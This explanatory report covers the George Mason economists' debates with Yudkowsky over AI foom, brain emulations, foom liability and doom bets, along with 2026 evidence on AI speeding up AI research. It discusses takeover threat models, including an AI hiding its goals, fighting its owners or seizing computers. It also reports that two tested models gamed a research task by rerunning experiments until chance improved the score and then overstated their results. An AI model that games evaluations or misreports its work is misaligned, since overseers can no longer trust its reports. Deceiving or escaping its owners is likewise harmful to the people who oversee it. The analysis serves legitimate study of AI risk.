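# George Mason University's Economist-Bloggers and the Debates over AI Risk, 2008 to 2025

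## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute in 2008, and what has happened since?

Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok are economists at George Mason University, and all four have blogged for about twenty years. Cowen and Tabarrok founded Marginal Revolution in 2003. Caplan joined the group blog EconLog in 2005 and left it in 2022 for his own site, Bet On It. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on why people reason badly and how they might do better. Its most prolific early contributor was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whom Hanson knew from the Extropians, a futurist mailing list of the 1990s. Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong, in early 2009. The community that formed around the two sites calls itself rationalist, and many of its members think advanced AI could kill everyone.

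That fear depends partly on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It also depends on how fast AI improves. Rationalists use the word "foom" for one AI system improving itself very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability. If foom is likely, the makers of the first such system may get only one chance to align it. Many doom arguments, which hold that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, started from this idea.

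Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in about fifty posts in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, collected them in the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky stated his claim most precisely near the end of the debate, in a post titled *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that at some point in the development of AI, ability would rise fast (over weeks or hours) and locally (inside one system). That system would end up so far ahead of everyone else that it could soon produce technology that would take people decades.

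Yudkowsky began with the history of processes that design things. Natural selection built the human brain, but brains did not improve natural selection. People used their brains to build science and industry, but nothing they invented let them redesign the brain. In both cases, the products improved while the process that made them stayed almost the same. He argued that an AI able to write AI software would not have this limit, because it could produce a better version of itself. This is recursive self-improvement, in which gains in an AI's ability make it better at producing further gains.

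Yudkowsky based his second argument on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have built cities. He inferred that a modest change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to its abilities.

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of recursion on growth by imagining chip engineers whose minds run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit within three years. He did not offer this as a forecast, but he did conclude that a self-improving system would probably either stall, because its improvements stopped yielding new ones, or keep accelerating. Steady growth would require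 returns to diminish at just the right rate.

In comments on Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky explained why the gains might stay in one place. He said the gap between competitors would widen the more differently they were built and the faster each one's output became an input to its next round of work. Differently built AIs would have trouble using each other's parts. One AI might also seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and keep the other AIs out. He added that whether a mind more powerful than all others harmed anyone would depend on its goals.

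### Hanson's case

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to run them through repeated rounds of improvement in secret, until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries at once and "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Ordinary economies are already full of tools that help make other tools, and these loops are part of why economies grow. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

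The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools, he wrote, need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

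Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak for the analogy to hold, because the tools made people only somewhat more productive and the same human brains did the thinking in every round. That objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Hanson's observation about small insights, since an AI redesigning itself might need thousands of them too.

Hanson's second argument took the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. The time the world economy takes to double in size fell from a few hundred thousand years among hunters to about a thousand among farmers and roughly fifteen under industry. Hanson thought another jump in growth quite possible, and he later described one version of it in his book *The Age of Em*. But the winners' share had shrunk over time. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace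 of any other, whereas farming and industry spread to many peoples, and many of them survived. Hanson credited this mainly to information leaking more easily, which lets firms copy their rivals, and partly to shared standards.

The sample is small, and the conclusion depends heavily on which events are included. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard. He left both farming and industry off his own list of precedents for a "world takeover" and included the arrival of human brains. In the cases he listed, the first mover kept nearly everything.

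Hanson also held that ability consists mostly of knowledge. In his post *I Heart Cyc*, he defended Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. On this view, a capable mind needs a vast number of separate pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery about the architecture of thought will put one team far ahead. A system that develops alone will also fall behind systems that trade knowledge with one another.

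Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to transform the world, perhaps abruptly, but they disagreed about whether the gains would stay inside one system or spread through the economy as they occurred. Yudkowsky recognized this disagreement early. When Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, Yudkowsky complained that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Take-off".

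### Why fast growth need not mean foom

A simple equation, devised for this report and not taken from either man's posts, separates the two questions. Let ability *I* start at 1 and grow according to d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 × *I*^*a* per year. The exponent *a* measures how strongly current ability contributes to further gains. If *a* is below 1, returns diminish; at 1, growth is exponential; above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

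| Year | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, and the equation would stop holding well before year 20 because of some shortage of chips, power or time for experiments. The first rows matter more in practice, because the three curves are hard to tell apart five years in.

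Hanson could accept any of these columns as a description of the whole economy, because the equation gives only a total and doesn't specify who owns it. If each improvement reaches every firm as it appears, even the right-hand column describes thousands of firms growing rapidly together. For foom, *I* has to stand for a single system that uses its own gains to improve further while the rest of the world does not use them.

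Copying takes time, which complicates this. Suppose rivals copy everything the leader does exactly one year late. When *a* is 1, the leader is always about a tenth ahead. When *a* is 1.5, it is about a fifth ahead at year 10 and has four times its rivals' ability at year 19. A fixed delay can therefore become decisive as growth speeds up, so Hanson's position requires copying to speed up along with invention.

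### Later rounds, 2011 to 2017

The two men debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki article *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which shares its title with the e-book. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson made little of the win because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. In his write-up, he now thought the disagreement depended on whether the undiscovered insights into thinking in general come in a few large lumps or in many small ones. A team that had one large lump to itself could gain the lead Yudkowsky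 feared.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a research programme. It examines the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve its hardware or algorithms. He argued that the fossil record puts some limits on the answer. Brains in the human line kept growing for millions of years even though they used a lot of energy, so the benefits of extra intelligence must have continued to outweigh the energy it required. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns the value of intelligence to apes and is much weaker evidence of how hard it is for an engineer to find the next improvement. The paper has no equation for predicting when an intelligence explosion would happen or how fast it would be.

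In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because a simple, general design had done better without centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the progress, which was faster than even he had expected. Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools, such as those for sorting lists and linear regression, that achieved superhuman results on particular tasks, and that a collection of such tools had never come close to general intelligence. Hanson's reply was a good one at the time. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily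 play itself millions of times, but most work doesn't have these features.

### The evidence by late 2026

AI now speeds up AI development. The best evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval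 of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it.

The estimate is uncertain, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also have to take much on trust. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

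Even so, a doubling would imply a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from its figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute grew at its old pace, the whole speed-up must have come from algorithms improving some two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that multiple, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

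Whether the speedup will compound depends, again, on the exponent *a*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour; more labour adds to the total research effort, unless experiments run short of compute; and more effort produces better models. METR's findings led him to think that the first link is much stronger than he had supposed and the other two slightly stronger. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but still "far from inevitable". One year at double speed cannot settle whether the speedup will compound, because different values of *a* give similar results at first, as in the early rows of the table.

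People are still part of this loop. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested what happens without them. They and their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes a separate test, also found that agents lacked sufficient creativity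 and judgment.

Anthropic in 2026 therefore looks more like Hanson's UberTool, a firm that uses its tools to improve them and keeps the best evidence of how it does so to itself, than like Yudkowsky's lone machine. Hanson thought Engelbart's team had not become radically more productive by using its own tools, even at improving those tools. If Cotra's arithmetic is even roughly right, Anthropic's tools have made its staff radically more productive, and the Engelbart precedent is now much less persuasive.

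The record favours Hanson on the spread of gains, since no company has pulled away from the rest as the first humans did. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the leaders. For each one, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

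However, these gaps compare public releases, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters because a foom would begin in private. The gaps are also measured in calendar days. If METR's estimate holds for the models on Raschka's chart, 93 days at the present pace brings about as much progress as six months did at the old one, so a leader can gain ground while the gap in days stays the same. Hanson's view would be hard to defend if the gap widened while progress sped up, but so far the gap has moved up and down without a clear trend.

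General-purpose models count most against Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of separate pieces. A single network, trained mostly on text, now writes software, answers legal questions and runs machine-learning experiments. Its developers did not type in facts one by one, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc, or buy its skills from many specialist suppliers. Hanson's 2017 reply about sorting and regression no longer works, because these systems are general in the sense he said such tools were not.

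Much of his argument survives in another form. The models' ability comes from a vast amount of writing by millions of people, which is accumulated knowledge even if no one assembled it by hand. Small insights also still seem to matter. When Owen and Bye's team ran the same task on newer models, whose training data probably included the human invention, the models had the central idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had.

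Yudkowsky did not foresee the route to today's AI either. In 2008 he had little patience with attempts to build intelligent systems without understanding them, and he expected insight to matter more than scale. The laboratories instead relied on networks that they understand poorly and on enormous quantities of chips and electricity, most of which they buy from other firms. In 2008 Hanson listed this kind of interdependence among the things that limit a winner's lead, because part of each gain goes to the suppliers.

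## What future did Hanson expect instead of foom?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described in detail how machines might set off an economy-wide boom. His scenario starts with the em, his word for a brain emulation: a working computer model of a particular human brain. He supposed that ems would arrive within about a century, while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability.

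### From a scanned brain to a new economy

Emulation needs scanners detailed enough to show a brain's cells and the connections between them, models that predict what signals each kind of cell sends out in response to the signals it receives, and computers cheap enough to run all these models together. Nobody has to understand how a brain thinks, because the em reproduces the signals of one existing brain and so should have that person's memories, skills and habits.

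A firm that wants a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people, but because ems are cheap to copy, it could instead find one outstanding programmer and rent hardware for a thousand copies. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another copy, and every extra copy pushes wages down. Hanson estimated that once ems from about a thousand scanned people competed for jobs, almost all wages would settle within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He compared this with life before industry, when most people earned barely enough to live on. Ems would not go hungry, since comfort in virtual reality is cheap, but they would spend most of their time working.

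Employers could save more with short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of an em surgeon. The hospital lets the em sleep well once and stores a copy. Each day the hospital runs the rested copy until it tires, then deletes it and starts again from the stored version, so one night's sleep is enough for years of operations. Hanson expected spurs to do most em work. He thought ems would see the end of a spur more as a few hours they would not remember than as a death.

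Ems run at different speeds. An em running twice as fast needs hardware that costs roughly twice as much per hour, but it also gets twice as much done, so employers can pick whatever speed suits the job. Managers run fast so they can coordinate more people, and retired ems run slowly to make their savings last. Hanson took a thousand times human speed as typical for a working em. At that speed an em lives almost three years in one day, and an hour's flight feels like forty days, so ems crowd into a few dense cities and meet in virtual reality.

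Copied labour would also speed up growth. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, which means it grows 4.7 percent a year. Hanson estimated that today's factories could reproduce their own machinery in one to three months. But people take some twenty years to raise and train, so a shortage of workers holds growth back. Ems would remove that limit because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Based on this and the historical trend, Hanson estimated that an em economy would double every few weeks. Even doubling once a month would multiply output by 4,096 in a year.

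Biological humans would be too slow to compete for jobs, so they would retire and live off capital, such as shares and land. If their investments kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. People with no investments would get none of this growth. Living off capital would also require ems to respect human property. Hanson hoped they would, partly because retired ems would live on savings too and want the same legal protection. He expected the whole era to last a year or two by human clocks, which a typical em would experience as one to two thousand years. He did not try to predict what would follow.

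### Objections to the em scenario

Alexander admired the book but thought Hanson had the order of inventions wrong. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Alexander pointed out that published surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than fifty years, and that Hanson did not seem to have asked any neuroscientist for a similar estimate for emulation. He added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and in 2016 the OpenWorm project still could not reproduce the behaviour of a tiny worm.

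Alexander was right about the order of inventions. General-purpose AI now does a good deal of skilled work, while emulation researchers are still largely mapping brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram does not show how each connection behaves or how it changes with experience.

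Hanson's argument about wages does not depend on scanned brains, however. An employer can copy any software worker for the price of the hardware, so an AI that can do a whole job should push pay for that job towards the cost of computing. But his reassurance that the new workers would be recognizably human applies only to ems.

Alexander doubted that ems would stay human for long. Hanson allowed for small "tweaks" to their minds, but Alexander thought competition would favour employers who gave ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or who controlled their reward centres, until ems could think only about the task in front of them. He saw little difference between that future and an economy of mindless machines trading with one another. He also objected that Hanson had dismissed foom as a comic-book plot while predicting that civilization would pass from humans to ems within a couple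 of years. Hanson offered to debate him, but Alexander declined, mostly because he hates live debates.

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a ten-point assessment, Caplan predicted that humans would stay in charge of AIs with robot-like minds, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to humans. Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute no work. Because ems would live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up to a large one within a human lifetime.

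As an invented example, suppose each em generation lasts 25 subjective years and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking humans. At a thousandfold speed, forty generations pass in a year and 1,200 in thirty years, which makes the chance of at least one attack over thirty years about 70 percent. Over the two years Hanson expected the em era to last, the chance is about 8 percent. The short era therefore helps humans if whatever comes next is safer. However, Caplan expected the risk per generation to rise as ems developed an identity of their own.

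Hanson later answered this kind of fear with the general argument that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that any group that seizes others' property has to worry about being the next target. Working adults could band together and rob the retired today, but they don't. Today's workers expect to retire themselves, however, while no em will ever become a biological human. Humans' protection would therefore have to come from retired ems, whose own savings would be at risk if humans were robbed.

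Caplan also denied that the world economy would ever double in a year, let alone a month, because he saw too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Hanson's factory figures show how fast machines can make more machines when workers, materials and permits are all available, so they don't settle the disagreement.

### The case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson said he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He expected it to arrive through many small advances, as most technology has, which affects how soon people should prepare. If AI could appear in one jump at any time in the next two centuries, each year would carry a risk of about half a percent, and work should begin at once. But if progress is steady and researchers are still far from human-level AI, the risk in the next few years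 is much smaller. Hanson compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He preferred to save the resources until there were real systems to study.

Hanson still held his position after ChatGPT's release and restated it in *AI Risk Again* in March 2023. He wrote that at some point in the next few centuries the economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause and now treated ems as only one form AI might take. He thought a decade would give firms plenty of time to notice alignment problems through ordinary testing.

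Hanson estimated the difficulty of controlling AI from what economists call rents, the extra benefits that leaders take at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Companies are already far more capable than any one person, yet competition keeps these rents tolerable. He thought humans could afford to pay AI managers two or four times as much in rents. If managers now took a hypothetical 5 percent of a firm's income, AI managers who took four times as much would get 20 percent, and an economy that doubled every few months would soon make up the loss. He expected some firms to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but no single firm to be large enough to endanger everyone. He was more afraid that regulators would stop AI altogether, as he believed they had stopped most of what nuclear power could have achieved.

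*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a LessWrong contributor who shared Yudkowsky's fears, argued that growth trends cannot be used to predict what a machine much more intelligent than people would do. The contributor compared this to predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity, which requires knowing how bombs work. The reply also rejected comparisons with past centuries, because people in 1500 had no reason to expect a technology within a decade or two that would wipe them out if they failed to control it at the first attempt.

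Hanson replied in the comments that his critic kept using the powers of a finished superintelligence to explain why its owners had missed its early growth. He was right that the explanation has to rely on abilities the system has at that early stage. Another commenter met this requirement by arguing that developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous and no automatic way to stop a training run that produced them. Hanson responded that firms watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. Watching revenue does not help with a system that behaves well until it can take control. Even ordinary faults can escape notice for a long time. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went undetected for about two years.

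Hanson's views changed little between 2019 and 2023, and his 2019 remark that the current AI boom looked like earlier ones has held up poorly. He said some evidence would influence him, including single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He has also said that he would pay more attention once AIs used a monologue with themselves to guide and improve useful work. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have sold reasoning models that do roughly this. His case for waiting has also weakened, because he wanted researchers to study control on concrete systems in real use, and by 2026 AI was doing enough work inside Anthropic for METR to measure its effect on the pace of research.

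### Six assumptions and their product

In April 2023 Hanson published a longer essay for a general audience, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, in Quillette. He thought the most likely future was "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and law and competition push those organizations to make their AIs behave. One fear he took seriously was that if AI took most jobs suddenly, people who owned neither AIs nor the things AIs need might starve. He proposed insurance that would pay out only in that event, from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that gained value.

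He gave foom much less credence. He had told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that its probability was below 1 percent, and the passage that a LessWrong user excerpted in a linkpost, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), has "much less than one percent". His reason was that the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". Reduced to six, they are:

1. An AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, and rivals do not learn the secret.
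2. The method improves its ability at a very wide range of tasks.
3. The gains continue over many orders of magnitude.
4. The AI becomes an agent that acts on goals of its own, instead of a tool.
5. Its goals change radically as it grows.
6. Its owners fail to notice, or fail to stop it in time.

Hanson based his doubts on general experience. He argued that big jumps in technology, techniques that improve nearly everything, and powerful secrets that one project keeps for long are all rare, and that all three together are rarer still. He did not give each assumption a number. If each has a 40 percent chance, the product is 0.4 percent, which fits his estimate. But the relevant chance for each assumption is its chance given that the earlier ones hold. If those chances are 80 percent each, the product is 26 percent.

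The higher figures are plausible for some steps because the steps are connected. An AI that has improved enormously at almost every task should also be better at hiding its goals from its owners. The result also depends on the number of steps, since splitting one step into two and giving each half the same middling probability makes the scenario look less likely. A commenter on the linkpost thought at least one step was unnecessary, since an AI might have the wrong goals before it begins to improve. Without that step, the product rises from 0.4 to 1 percent on the low figures and from 26 to 33 percent on the high ones.

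By late 2026, two of the assumptions look much easier to meet than they did. General-purpose models often improve at many tasks together, and companies sell AI agents that carry out long projects. The assumption of secrecy remains the best reason to doubt foom, because rivals have so far caught up with the leaders' public releases within months. Even a very low probability of foom would not make AI safe, because a slower loss of control could be just as permanent.

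### Fear of AI as "othering"

Hanson told Hanania that artificial life would eventually take over the Earth and that its values would probably differ a good deal from ours, but he objected to treating this as especially horrifying. He thought much of the fear of AI was othering, which means marking out a group as dangerously different so that everyone else will unite against it. He attributed the rest largely to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. In his view, people have usually done better by trading with strangers than by trying to dominate them.

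Hanson expects AIs to be fairly similar to us, because firms will design them to fill jobs that people now hold, and because laws will restrain them as they restrain people. He also expects our own descendants to be very different from us, even without AI, because values have always drifted. If both are true, he argues, it makes little sense to fear future AIs so much more than future humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in his 2024 essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. He noted that Yudkowsky and others who share his fears care about the welfare of conscious machines and have no objection to minds made of silicon. He also argued that some differences justify fear, such as a liking for murder. Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs will have human-like values because firms will train them for human jobs. He added that today's laws would not necessarily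 protect people once AIs held most of the military and physical power.

Carlsmith was more troubled by Hanson's point about drifting values. If our descendants, even without AI, would come to want things that we would find worthless even after careful thought, then anyone who cares about the future would seem to have a reason to control what those descendants value. Yet most people are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. One answer is that Aristotle, given good enough arguments, would have agreed that slavery is wrong, so he too would be glad. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks competition and circumstance have changed values much more than reasoning has. His point about drift is a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to fix human values permanently, but not a reason to accept an AI that would kill people now living.

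### Foom liability

Hanson also looked for a policy that would make sense whether or not he was right about foom. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he proposed making AI owners pay extra damages when their systems cause harm in ways that resemble the early stages of a foom. Liability would be strict, so owners would pay even if they had been careful, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Owners who might face large claims would have to carry insurance.

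The damages are *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*. *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers for lawmakers to choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people on purpose;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
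- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and an AI does $10 million of damage. The owner owes $22 million if the AI met one condition and about $2.8 billion if it met all eight. Because the formula adds *M* to the harm, an AI that met every condition but did almost no damage would still cost its owner at least $256 million.

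Extinction would leave nobody to sue, but Hanson argued that for every complete foom there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries to deceive or escape its owners and fails. Firms that worked to avoid the penalties for near misses would also make the worst case less likely. When a reader asked what would count, Hanson said that the AI must have hurt someone whom its owner had a duty to protect, and that at least one of the eight conditions must have been present. LawAI, a research institute, has made a similar case for punitive damages when a small harm could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe.

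Other readers doubted that the penalties would work, since a firm that caught its AI trying to escape might keep quiet about it. Hanson replied that firms would still want to prevent incidents they hoped to hide, because some would come to light, and he welcomed the idea that insiders might profit by exposing them. A harder problem is that many people who fear foom expect a capable AI to wait until it is almost certain to win, which would leave few near misses to punish. Hanson pointed out that the policy would cost the industry little if near misses were rare. But it would also do little to prevent a foom. Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

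## Why does Caplan bet against AI doom, and what do his bets measure?

Hanson expected machines to surpass people eventually but disputed how it would happen. Caplan doubted that superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, would arrive at all. He responded to the 2013 e-book of the foom debate in a post on Econlib (2013), the site that hosts EconLog. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it ever arrived, would do so gradually and in many places at once, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

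### Caplan's reasons

Caplan bet against AI doom mainly because he thought that clever people do not make themselves cleverer. Adults with high IQs rarely get smarter as they age, and neither do people who spend their careers studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so even a mind that could improve itself should gain less from each round than from the one before.

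Readers objected that the experience of clever adults is a poor guide to AI, because engineers can rewrite software but people cannot edit their own brains. They also pointed out that a process can level off far above the human range. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than a person's, with no other improvement, would already be formidable. Both objections are sound. Caplan's argument about levelling off counts against unlimited growth in intelligence, but people could lose control of an AI well short of that.

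Caplan wrote that he falls back on "I'll believe it when I see it" when a prediction contradicts everything he observes. A reader asked whether he would have said the same about the first atomic bomb or fled Hiroshima. The rule works well for claims about what AI can do, since anyone can test a new model and change their mind, but badly for predictions of extinction, since nobody would survive to do so.

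Ten years later, in *AI Bet!*, Caplan added an argument from base rates, in this case how often new technologies disappoint. He estimated that at least 95 percent of them grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. A reader replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right about nearly every technology but wrong about every one that transforms the world.

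However, even if 95 percent of new technologies fall short of what was promised, that base rate can justify ignoring publicity but not a good test. Suppose one new technology in twenty works as promised, and a test gives a result that is twenty times as likely for such a technology as for the rest. The chance that this technology is an exception then rises from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

### The 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky

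In 2016 Caplan challenged people who lose sleep over one possible catastrophe and not others to explain why. He named AI as one of several disasters he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky answered by asking which of four statements Caplan denied:

1. An intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so AIs will not automatically be kind.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would not hate people, but it could use their atoms.
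3. AIs may gain ability very quickly, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem that someone has to solve.

Yudkowsky then explained why he expected the problem to be hard. A rocket puts far more stress on its parts than a bridge does, so building one takes more care than bridge builders are used to. He thought superhuman intelligence would strain ordinary machine-learning practice in the same way. A probe to Neptune has to work the first time because nobody can repair it. As in cryptography, an intelligent opponent may search for any flaw the designers missed. He also saw no sign that people trying to build general AI checked their plans as carefully as engineers check an ordinary bridge.

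Caplan's optimism rested partly on technology's long record of benefiting people. Yudkowsky accepted the record but thought a known cause of disaster should override it. If astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would not change its path. Human brains also produced all of that past progress, so it may not continue once other minds do the work.

The asteroid comparison assumes much of what Caplan disputed. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from laws they have tested thousands of times, and no theory of AI behaviour is nearly as well tested. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, writing that the laws governing AI would not, and should not, seem so clear to most people, but that those people could still understand why someone might worry.

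Caplan's writings conflict most clearly with the third of the four statements. In his 2013 post he denied that there would be runaway growth in intelligence, and in 2023 he argued that there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be. He has also defended answering some arguments with "Bah!", on the ground that their premises are less obvious than his own. A reader of Bet On It replied that people could have used the same rule to dismiss the idea that humans descend from apes.

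### The prepaid bet

Someone who bets on the end of the world cannot collect after winning. In 2012 Garett Jones, another George Mason economist, suggested a way around this as a guest blogger on EconLog. *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post, summarized his idea. In this prepaid bet, the pessimist receives money at once and enjoys it while the world lasts. If the world survives, the pessimist repays it with interest and a penalty for being wrong. Readers of the post pointed out that a person who expects to die next year may spend everything and be unable to repay. One suggested using a house as collateral, since its owner could go on living in it.

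Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, whatever else AI has done. He also wins if someone deliberately used an AI they controlled to end the world in a specific way, because the AI would have done what its user wanted.

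Yudkowsky explained in the comments that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. This gave Yudkowsky the half-joking idea of using Caplan's luck to save the world.

The payment doubles over thirteen years, equivalent to a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year. Caplan regarded the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

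A simple reading of the terms gives a break-even probability of doom. If money otherwise earns 2 percent a year after inflation, $100 grows to $129 by 2030. If *p* is the chance of doom, the expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), which equals $129 when *p* is about 35 percent. On this reading, Yudkowsky should accept the bet only if he thinks doom is more likely than that, and Caplan only if he thinks it is less likely.

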